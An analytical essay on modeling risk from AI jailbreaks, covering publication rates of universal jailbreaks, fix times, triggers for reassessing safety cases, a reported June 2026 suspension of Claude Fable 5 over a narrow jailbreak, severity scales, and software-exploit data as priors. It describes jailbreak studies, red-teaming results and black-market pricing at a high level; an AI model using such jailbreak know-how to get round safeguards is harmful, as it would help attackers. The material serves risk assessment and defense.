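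*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks and finds that AI adds to the risk in seven. The increase comes from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and more damage per attack, and no single factor dominates. Clymer and colleagues' model varies only the chance of success. That may suit a weapon few people would try to build, but it seems less suitable for hacking. The sizes of the other effects remain uncertain, though, and the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

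### Saved answers

The formula 0.12 + 0.38 × A assumes that a fix ends the model's help, but a user can save the answers and use them after the fix. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that non-experts might use a model to make a plan quickly and then carry it out over a longer period without AI. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it believed people with weeks or months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice.

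Leaving them out makes a large difference in the example. Suppose each attacker gets everything useful the first time an attack is available during the project, and from then on does as well as someone with constant access. At 17.6 attacks a year and five-day fixes, an attacker waits an average of about 16 days for the first opportunity and has saved answers for the other 74. Successes rise to 0.43 a year, almost twice the ceiling. Two-day fixes lower that only to 0.42. Faster repair still helps if attacks take time to spread, because fewer people obtain one before it stops working.

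An Anthropic trial provides some evidence that short access can help. In the trial, 24 people with a science or engineering background but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The eight who used a model without safeguards had two days, and their plans scored significantly higher than those of the eight who had only internet search tools. The trial was small and tested only planning. Someone carrying out a plan in a laboratory will run into problems they didn't think to ask about while the attack still worked.

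Clymer and colleagues' model assumes that novices fulfill a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing meaningful from extra ones, which makes stockpiling answers almost useless. In the safety case, hypothetical experts put the useful maximum at three a day. At that rate, a five-day window yields 15 answers, less than a quarter of the 65 in the earlier illustration. Someone who knew what to ask could presumably get all 65 in an afternoon. Extra answers are least valuable to someone who has to finish one step before knowing what to ask next, so the assumption seems more plausible for laboratory work than for a project that is mostly reading and planning.

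### Harm from a few requests

Some projects are too short for the model to apply. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the question of harms that happen quickly. If the example's attempts took five days instead of 90, with the same chances of success, an unfixed break would push the total over the ceiling in 1.3 days.

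People with short projects can also choose when to start. At 17.6 published attacks a year, someone with a two-day project waits three weeks on average for the next attack. If all ten attackers wait, each has a 5% chance of success, and the expected total is 0.50 successes a year. Fixing attacks in five days instead of ten would make no difference, because either leaves enough time for a two-day project.

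Hacking is the most obvious case, since one answer may be enough to cause harm. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks allows a rater to raise the score because of a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. A narrow jailbreak doesn't count towards the publication rate λ, so the model would leave out the harm it causes.

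### Jailbreaks that weaken the answers

The assumptions tested so far may make the estimate too low. The simulation also assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as one without safeguards, which may make the estimate too high. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that one automated attack cut a model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by up to 91%, and that more capable models lost no less accuracy than weaker ones.

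The remaining eight people in the Anthropic trial used a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. They did no better than the internet-only group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak seriously degraded the model's answers but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same. In Anthropic's public challenge, passing answers averaged about 69% of an unguarded model's score for detail, partly because people moved on as soon as they passed.

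Later work by Anthropic researchers undermines this reassurance for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%, and an automated attack that was highly effective against Anthropic's classifiers reduced its accuracy by only 2%. The paper recommends that safety cases for leading models not assume that jailbreaks meaningfully degrade answers.

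The studies disagree about whether capability helps. Zhu and colleagues' results are the better guide to current systems because they tested newer models, and most of their jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. However, for each combination of jailbreak and question set, they reported the best result from ten ways of asking. A novice who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one couldn't pick the best of the ten and might lose more.

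If losing 7.7% of accuracy meant losing 7.7% of the added chance of success, the example's total with five-day fixes would fall only from 0.201 to 0.195. With Haiku's 33.1% loss, it would fall to 0.17. The real effect could be larger, because errors can accumulate over a long project. If a project had 20 steps that each depended on one answer, with no second tries, a 7.7% loss at every step would cut the chance of success by 80%, though in practice people can often notice a failed step and try again. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that require more reasoning. In a preliminary test where the model carried out a task instead of answering questions, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

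### The moving baseline

The added danger from a jailbreak also depends on what attackers could do without it, which changes over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the capability gain falls to zero once every scanner can detect the flaw. On the draft scale, a jailbreak with zero gain gets the lowest rating, no matter how public or easy to use it is.

The same reasoning affects what the safeguards should block. Anthropic aims to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and prefers to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. The set of blocked vulnerabilities should shrink as other models improve. Anthropic argued similarly when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison, it said that the reported jailbreak had found only minor, already known flaws,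 which other public models could find without a bypass. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing in that demonstration. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and a demonstration doesn't show the most a jailbreak can do.

Downloadable models make the change hard to reverse because, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out, nobody can recall them. The baseline can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and AISI notes that other parts of a harmful project may get easier.

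Suppose a free model raises the chance of success without the developer's model from 1% to 3%, while a jailbroken version of the developer's model still gives 5%. Attackers who can't get past the developer's safeguards will use the free model, so the total is 0.30 successes a year even if nobody jailbreaks the developer's model. Public attacks on 21% of days add 0.04, compared with about 0.08 before. The uplift from the developer's model has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, but the total has risen from 0.20 to 0.34.

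Whether the developer still meets its limit depends on how it defined the limit. With the original baseline of 0.10, a ceiling of 0.22 on total successes was the same as a ceiling of 0.12 on uplift. After the change, the developer is far over the ceiling on total successes but well under the one on uplift. Clymer and colleagues' top claim concerns the increase in risk that the assistant causes, so their safety case would still hold. That is reasonable if the question is whether withdrawing this model would help, since attackers would still have the free one.

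But if every developer measures uplift against everyone else's models, their reports can omit the harm they cause together. If two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, each can correctly report zero uplift, because attackers would switch to the other model if it withdrew its own. Together, the two releases have still raised the example's total from 0.10 to 0.50.

A fixed baseline avoids this. In its 2025 report on protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic compared harm with a world in which attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023. Its draft cyber scale instead uses the tools available on the day of the assessment. The same jailbreak could count as a serious increase in harm by the first standard and as no increase by the second. But a fixed baseline can lead a developer to block help that anyone can get elsewhere,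 which hinders legitimate users and has little effect on attackers. According to thezvi, Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given what other developers offer in its August 2026 Risk Report.

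## When the argument must be reopened

In the worked example, risk reaches its ceiling of 0.22 successes a year when a public attack is available on 26% of days. A developer that expects outsiders to search harder over time can forecast when availability will reach that level, then subtract the time it needs to notice the change, decide what to do and act. The result is the latest day it can start reassessing the safety case and still stay under the ceiling.

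### Working back from the ceiling

Availability is 1 − e^(−λτ), so the publication rate at which it reaches a limit A* is

λ* = −ln(1 − A*)/τ

With A* at 26.3% and five-day fixes, λ* is 22.3 attacks a year. The clean red-teaming result allowed a rate λ₀ of up to 17.6 at release. If search effort doubles every year and the safeguards stay equally hard to break, the rate climbs from λ₀ to λ* in

t = log₂(λ*/λ₀) years

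which is about 124 days. With two-day fixes, the climb takes about 606 days. Halving the repair time always adds a year, because search effort then has to double once more to reach the ceiling.

These are expiry dates for the evidence. From day 124 on, the test no longer shows that risk is below the ceiling. Nothing will necessarily go wrong that day, since 17.6 was an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower.

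Suppose the developer needs 10 days to decide on a response and 20 to carry it out. It needs no time to notice a date already in its calendar.

| Mean time to fix an attack | Attacks a year that reach the ceiling | Evidence expires | Latest start of the reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 56 | Day 606 | Day 576 |
| 5 days | 22 | Day 124 | Day 94 |
| 6 days | 19 | Day 28 | Two days before release |

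If fixes take six days, the developer is under the ceiling at release but has too little time to respond before reaching it. The developer would have to speed up its fixes or gather more evidence before releasing the model.

A second clean test of 1,700 hours would, on its own, leave the expiry date at day 124, because it puts the same ceiling on finds per hour (λ) as the first test and outsiders have kept increasing their search. If the hours from the first test still count, the developer has 3,400 clean hours, the ceiling on λ halves, and the evidence lasts until day 489. Extending it by another year would take 6,800 clean hours in total. The old hours count only if neither the safeguards nor the attackers' methods have changed much, which becomes harder to believe as the test ages.

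### Dates, events, rates and prices

A review date is the simplest trigger, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. Its false alarms are reviews that take staff time but find nothing new. It also misses whatever happens between reviews. If search effort doubled every six months instead of every year, then with five-day fixes the evidence would expire after 62 days, before the planned reassessment began. If a public tool made searching ten times as productive, the evidence would expire immediately.

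An event trigger reopens the safety case after such surprises. At 17.6 attacks a year, a trigger based on the publication of any universal jailbreak would reopen it about every three weeks, usually for an attack that the developer was about to fix anyway. For a model as weakly protected as Grok 4.5, the trigger would always be active.

A better trigger is an attack that still works after a set number of days. If safeguards fail completely and nobody fixes them, the example's risk crosses the ceiling after about 24 days. A developer that needs a week to decide and three days to restrict access should therefore act on any attack that still works on day 14. If repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five days, about 6% of attacks last that long, which means roughly one alarm a year. In about 86% of those alarms, the fix would have arrived before day 24 anyway. It seems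 acceptable to respond to those unnecessarily in order to catch the rest.

Event triggers don't work for attacks the developer hasn't heard of. People can also disagree about whether the event has happened, as Anthropic and the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator did over Claude Fable 5. A rule that depends on the word "universal" has to specify how many requests an attack must work on and who checks that it does.

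A developer could instead measure how often attacks appear and reassess when the rate exceeds its forecast, but small counts vary a lot by chance. At 17.6 attacks a year, about 4.3 appear in an average 90-day period, and a trigger of nine or more would go off by chance in 3% of periods. When the true rate has reached 22.3 a year and the developer is at its ceiling, the same trigger would go off in only 11% of periods. Telling the two rates apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection would take about five years of counting. By then, search effort would have doubled five times.

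Measured availability is somewhat more useful because it also reflects slow repairs. A single attack that works for 30 days of a 90-day period puts availability at 33%, well above the limit. Anthropic's 2025 forecast of at most one day in five to ten could serve as an availability trigger. Like the event trigger, an availability trigger misses attacks that circulate privately.

Black-market prices might reveal some of those. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its bounty program could become less effective if universal jailbreaks proved to be worth more than it paid, since finders would have a reason to sell them elsewhere. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is concerned about low prices instead, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they cost less than a novice might conceivably spend. Novices in that safety case have less than $30,000.

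The two concerns can apply to the same sale. When Anthropic's top bounty was $26,000, a novice could just afford a $28,000 jailbreak, and its finder would have earned more by selling it than by claiming the bounty. After the top bounty rose to $45,000, any single sale that earned more than the bounty would have been too expensive for a novice. But a seller can sell the same jailbreak repeatedly, and ten copies at $5,000 each bring in more than the bounty. A useful trigger would therefore compare the bounty with the seller's likely total income from the jailbreak.

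Prices are also hard to interpret. They may rise because stronger safeguards have made jailbreaks scarce, or because the model has become more useful to criminals. An advertised jailbreak may be a fraud, and an attack that someone posts for free has no price. Measuring the cost of an attack avoids some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, so a buyer with the same tools would have little reason to pay thousands for a jailbreak of either model.

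Of these triggers, the rate looks like the weakest, at least while there are only a few attacks. A review date combined with a limit on how long any attack may stay unfixed would cover both slow growth and sudden failure. Neither covers private attacks, which a developer depends on informants to learn about.

### Rules for reassessment

Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies. The developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing the safeguards throughout deployment, with red-teamers who may spend months searching for jailbreaks. If it predicts from a test that risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

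The third policy, like the expiry dates, relies on a forecast. The developer tests whether risk would stay below the threshold for the next month, the time it allows itself to respond, even if the safeguards suddenly failed. Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary and stands for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. They recommend rehearsing the response before release, which would give a developer some basis for its figure.

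They word the deadline in two ways. In the outline of the safety case, the month starts when the developer identifies risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which would allow up to a month of excessive risk. Only the first wording fits the argument, because the top claim is that risk stays below the threshold. They also warn that overly cautious evaluations can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

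Anthropic's rules of May 2025 were commitments by a real developer. Anthropic listed seven things that it would monitor:

- changes to its threat models, such as the number of potential attackers or the length of access they need
- lasting changes in its safeguards
- inconsistencies between the products through which people reach its models
- public availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks
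- the security of accounts exempt from the classifiers
- whether the classifiers cover all the areas of concern
- whether the bounty program pays enough and attracts enough people

If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company would also reassess the whole argument at least once a year. It would consider all seven items before releasing a substantially different model, putting an existing model into a new product, or offering a new form of access such as fine-tuning.

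The list is broad, but most of its items are subjects to watch and don't specify what observations would require anyone to act. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk. The list gives no figures for this. The availability forecast gave one, but Anthropic said only that it would "consider costly remediations" if jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected. It described its other possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, as illustrations and not commitments.

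Even a well-chosen subject doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the problem. Anthropic committed to checking that its safeguards were working across different products, yet its classifiers against biological weapons stayed off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. An annual review can also come too late. In the worked example, it would come 241 days after the evidence expired if fixes took five days, but 241 days before if they took two. In practice, Anthropic has published assessments more often than once a year, with Risk Reports about six months apart in February and August 2026.

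### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic's monitoring rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first major dispute over reopening a safety argument after release was about hacking, and the US government forced a decision.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. The company also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. But according to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its model card that AISI had developed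 a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

On Thursday, Amazon warned senior officials that its researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information related to cyberattacks. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests for that reason. Amazon had a mixed interest in the outcome, since IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but also as a competitor.

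Officials then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Financial Express's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

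The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those at Anthropic, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS writes that the United States had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about almost everything that mattered for the decision. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks adds that the administration acted reluctantly and hoped to see the model return. He also rejected the claim that the jailbreak was minor, and New Kerala (2026)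 quotes him as finding it hard to fathom how a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable could not be serious.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening as the order, called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The security expert Kate Moussouris, quoted by Willison, gave a similar account. She said the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others, and asked the models to review both for security issues.

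After two weeks of joint review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that three weaker models had found the same flaws when it tested them: Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. The tests reveal less about what else the same technique might have extracted from Fable 5, which was presumably the government's worry. Anthropic says the demonstration exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and describes the behavior as routine defensive work in a borderline area. But Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. By that standard, the safeguards failed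 in one case, even if the failure was harmless.

There was also no public evidence that the method had spread widely. The main reason for doubt is a report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. Financial Express says the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the matter with it and that it blocks access from inside China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* says it was unclear which organization had gained access to the model, or how.

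Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 had been in public use for three days before it went offline, and it returned on July 1 after 19 days.

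Anthropic objected that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. This is a convincing argument against using any narrow jailbreak as a trigger, since every model would meet that condition, whether dangerous or safe. But the government didn't claim that any narrow jailbreak was enough. It thought this one was serious, and the two sides had no agreed way to determine whether it was.

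CNAS recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. The response would depend on severity, ranging from patching the specific vulnerability to broader corrections or identity checks and, at the most severe, cutting off public access. The process would have to be fast, because time spent on assessment reduces the time left to respond. In June, the government decided about a day after Amazon's warning, while Anthropic's joint review took two weeks.

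### A severity scale as a decision rule

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks by capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, and discoverability. A fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, if the jailbreak would do more harm combined with other unfixed weaknesses, or if no fix is likely soon.

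On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding offered no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0, but on Sacks's description the gain would have been high. The scale wouldn't have ended the dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether other available tools could do the same things as the jailbroken model, which someone could test. The rater would still have to decide whether to score only what the researchers had demonstrated or to look for the worst their technique could do.

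The draft is incomplete as a trigger because it attaches hardly any actions to its severity levels. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to create a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a response that starts then comes too late to prevent the harm. For the levels in between, Anthropic set no deadline and didn't say at what point it would withdraw a model.

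Version 1.0 of the Frontier Model Forum's framework has four similar criteria. A jailbreak gets the top grade for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as one without safeguards. It gets the top grade for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

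That could change the rating of an attack like the one the government believed it had seen. Under Anthropic's draft, a powerful jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, which lowers its total. If capability gain sets a floor, secrecy can't lower the rating below it. A floor seems right for a trigger, since an attack can become public overnight while a repair takes days. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

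## What software exploit data can supply

The worked example's inputs are invented, but researchers have data on similar quantities in software security. Since the 1990s, they have recorded when people found, disclosed, exploited and fixed flaws. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, corresponds to a jailbreak, and a patch corresponds to a fix for the jailbreak. Some of the software figures could serve as priors, meaning rough starting ranges that later data can narrow, but only where jailbreaks behave enough like exploits. The similarity is much closer for some inputs than for others.

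### From a known flaw to a ready-made attack

In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) studied the flaws with the most incidents in the records of the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of computer break-ins. The flaws were in phf, a directory program for websites; IMAP, a mail server; and BIND, which matches internet names to addresses. The researchers read the incident summaries for 1996 to 1999 and counted only confirmed intrusions. They compared when these intrusions happened with the day someone disclosed each flaw and the day someone scripted it by releasing a program or recipe that people could use without understanding how it worked.

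| Flaw | Disclosed | First known script | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf | February 5, 1996 | June 1996 | About four months |
| IMAP, first flaw | March 2, 1997 | May 1, 1997 | 60 days |
| BIND | April 8, 1998 | Around June 1998 | Almost two months |
| IMAP, second flaw | July 10, 1998 | July 16, 1998 | 6 days |

Widespread intrusions followed the release of exploit scripts, though the researchers had expected intrusions to climb from the day of disclosure. Attackers hardly needed a script to exploit phf, yet intrusions didn't increase much until August 1996, six months after disclosure and about two months after the script came out. The flaw let attackers run any command, but the script only downloaded a password file, and most reported phf incidents went no further. Unskilled attackers apparently did whatever the script did. A jailbreak limits its users less, because they type in their own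 questions.

This supports counting an attack as published when someone posts a working prompt, not when a paper describes the technique. But the gaps in the table come from very few flaws, all of which attackers used heavily, and affected sites chose whether to report.

Skilled people can close the gap faster. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, report that the developers they studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit, with a range of 1 to 955 days. AI may have cut this to hours. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave AI agents public patches for Linux, which Android is built on, and had them write exploits for Android phones that did not yet have the patches. The agents succeeded with 17 of 152 candidate flaws, taking a median of 14.3 hours and $321 per success. Like the 50 hours in Anthropic's public challenge, these medians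 exclude failed attempts. Even so, a newly described technique could plausibly become a ready-made attack within about a day.

### The shape of an attack wave

Browne joined the same three researchers to fit a curve to the intrusion reports. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that the running total of incidents follows

total incidents = a + b√m

where m is the number of months since the wave began, and a and b differ for each flaw. The slope b was 240 for phf, 126 for IMAP and 60 for BIND. On this curve, incidents arrive fastest at the start and then thin out. For phf, it gives about 60 new incidents a month after four months and 30 a month after sixteen.

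That is consistent with the slow start of the S-curve in the worked example, because the incident counts are monthly. The invented S-curve reaches 97% in two weeks, so in monthly data it would look like a sudden start. The square-root formula can't describe those two weeks either, because its value of *a* for phf is −378, which makes the total negative for the first two and a half months. By then the developer of a hosted model would normally have fixed the jailbreak.

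The close fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a running total can only rise and most rising curves will fit it fairly well. The square-root curve explained 94% of the variation for phf, but a straight line explained 88%. A logarithmic curve fitted better than the square root for two flaws that Browne and colleagues used to check the model. The finding that attacks bunch together early seems reliable, and it means the first days of a repair matter more than the later ones. The size of the wave of attacks varied fourfold among three flaws, and the researchers needed a few months of data on a new flaw before they could predict it.

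### Attacks before publication

Availability counts only the days after someone publishes an attack, but software records show that attackers can exploit a flaw long before then. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the public knows of it or has a patch. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for zero-days in the download histories of 11 million Windows computers by checking whether files that antivirus software later linked to known flaws had appeared before those flaws were disclosed. They found 18 zero-days, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Security analysts had not previously identified 11 of the 18 as zero-days.

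Public records gave an exploit release date in only four of these cases. Each date fell within a day of the flaw's disclosure, although working exploits had already circulated for 8 to 30 months. A developer that dates jailbreaks by their first public post could also date them too late.

Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This increase supports treating publication as the dangerous moment, but its size is unusable as a prior because the range covers nearly five orders of magnitude, and because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. Much of the later growth also depended on computers whose owners hadn't installed a patch.

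They also measured how soon attacks followed disclosure. Of the flaws that attackers eventually used against these computers, 42% had an exploit in the data within 30 days of disclosure. An earlier study they cite found that hackers had written 94% of the exploits in three public archives within 30 days of disclosure. The two studies cover different flaws, but the gap suggests that an exploit can exist for some time before attackers use it widely. People may likewise post a jailbreak well before it causes any harm.

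### Secret attacks that someone else finds

If one person keeps a jailbreak secret, another may still discover it. Ablon and Bogart studied this problem in software, using data on more than 200 exploits that a private group of exploit developers collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that an exploit stays secret for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter last less than 18 months. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's secret flaws.

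These two figures are hard to reconcile. The average life of 6.9 years comes from a model with a constant hazard, which implies that outsiders find 13.5% of the flaws in a year. The 5.76% is a median over the years in the data, so a few years with many rediscoveries would hardly affect it. The think tank BASIC also considers the 5.7% figure too low and objects that some of the dates come from people's memories.

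The results depend heavily on whose exploits one studies. Exploits the group had bought from others stayed secret for only 1.4 years on average, which implies a 51% chance of discovery within a year if the hazard is constant. A separate study by the research institute RAND covers all kinds of flaws, not just secret exploits, and reports average life spans of about three years in the two longest-lived categories of software.

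Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that the 2017 data show how often flaws become public, whereas the policy debate is about how often rival spies find them in secret. This matters less for a model of published attacks, which needs to predict publication. A bigger problem is that software flaws usually become public together with a patch. Outsiders had disclosed 75 of the group's flaws by the end of the study, and 69 of these came with a security patch or advisory. Someone who posts a jailbreak on X usually gives the developer no time to prepare a fix first.

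Jailbreaks may be easier to rediscover than software flaws, because people can search for them in ordinary language, without source code or a test laboratory, and hobbyists build on one another's ideas. But Ablon and Bogart point out that rediscovery can be rare either because flaws are very hard to find or because there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. Every round of AISI's testing of GPT-5.6 found universal jailbreaks, which suggests that jailbreaks are more likely to be plentiful than scarce. If they are plentiful, each can stay secret for years while new ones keep appearing, so a low rediscovery rate would be no reason to expect a low publication rate.

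The software lifetimes shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks. If jailbreaks also lasted 6.9 years on average, the argument in the essay on hoarding jailbreaks would imply that an attacker should wait six and a half years before using one. The developer would almost certainly have retired the model by then. Programmers also removed 21 of the group's software flaws by accident while rewriting code, without anyone discovering them. Retraining a model could remove a secret jailbreak in the same way, and developers retrain often.

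### One hosted model and millions of phones

An Android fix starts in Linux, moves into several branches of Android's own kernel (the core of the system), and then reaches phones in an update. Shehada and Qian measured the delays for the 17 flaws their agents had exploited. Fixes that reached a kernel branch took a median of 21.5 days, but counting the branches that still had no fix raises the median to at least 71.4 days. A developer that averages only its finished repairs will similarly underestimate how long it was exposed.

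The median delay for Google's Pixel phones was 181 days, based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Of the Pixel updates examined, 64% were released still containing at least one of these flaws after it had become public. An earlier paper, *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019), found that Linux fixes took 325 days on average to appear in Android's security bulletins. The studies measure delays to different endpoints, so they don't show whether Google has become faster.

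Phone owners must then install the update, and many computer users never do. Intrusions through phf continued for more than two and a half years after a fix was available. *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) reports that attackers still have the most success with a flaw during the first two years after its disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras did not calculate a half-life for the use of the 18 flaws they studied, because 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to those flaws were still detecting attacks when the study ended.

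A hosted model has hardly any such tail, because all customers get a fix once the developer has deployed it on every platform, whether or not they wanted an update. Only downloadable models have a comparable tail. The Android delay would outweigh every other input to the calculation if it were applied to hosted models. At 3.5 published attacks a year, an exposure time of 181 days puts availability above 80%, compared with 5% for five-day fixes.

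Software fixes are more reliable than fixes to AI safeguards. A good patch removes the faulty code, so the exploit fails every time on a patched machine, while retraining a classifier only makes an attack less likely to work. Patches can also be flawed, and Bilge and Dumitras cite a study that found new bugs in over 10% of security patches. But a new bug doesn't necessarily revive the old attack, so that figure can't be used as an estimate of r, the probability that a fixed jailbreak returns in altered form.

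### Which figures to use

| Input | Software figure | Use for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a published technique to a ready-made attack | Hours to four months | Wide prior |
| Chance that someone else finds a secret attack within a year | 6% to 51% | Wide prior, perhaps too low |
| Timing of attacks once a script exists | Fast start, long decline | Shape only |
| Growth in attacks after disclosure | 2 to 100,000 times | Direction only |
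| Time a secret attack stays secret | 6.9 years on average | None |
| Time until users have a fix | Weeks to years | None for hosted models |

The prior for rediscovery affects how much a developer can expect to gain by paying for private reports. Suppose a developer buys and fixes 100 jailbreaks and, as in one version of the worked example, finders publish one in five of those they discover. Without the fixes, other people would have found between 6 and 51 of the 100 within a year and published between 1 and 10. These figures exclude jailbreaks the paid finders would have published themselves, a number that can't be estimated from software data. A range of 1 to 10 is too wide to set the price of a bounty, but the developer could narrow it by counting how often two people independently report the same jailbreak.

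## Evidence that would calibrate the model

Developers know when they stopped an attack from working and how many accounts tried it. People who monitor forums know when it appeared, and testers know the quality of the answers it produced. No public record seems to combine these facts for even one attack, so the best current evidence for each of the model's inputs comes from a different source.

The nearest thing to a count of attempts is a list of banned accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing the ones it knew most about. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The share may have risen because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic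 got better at documenting the dangerous ones. The list also leaves out everyone who escaped notice, and one person may have used several accounts.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures success against safeguards as the chance that a single attempt gets harmful chemical or biological help from a model, and it covers 54 models. In November 2026 it put Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2% for biological misuse. This is the chance of getting one harmful answer, which is much higher than the chance that a novice completes a weapon.

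| Parameter | Best present evidence | Record that would identify it | Who holds that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rate (λ) | No publicly known universal jailbreak in nine months, by Anthropic's count | Dated list of public attacks, each confirmed by a test | Forum watchers and developers |
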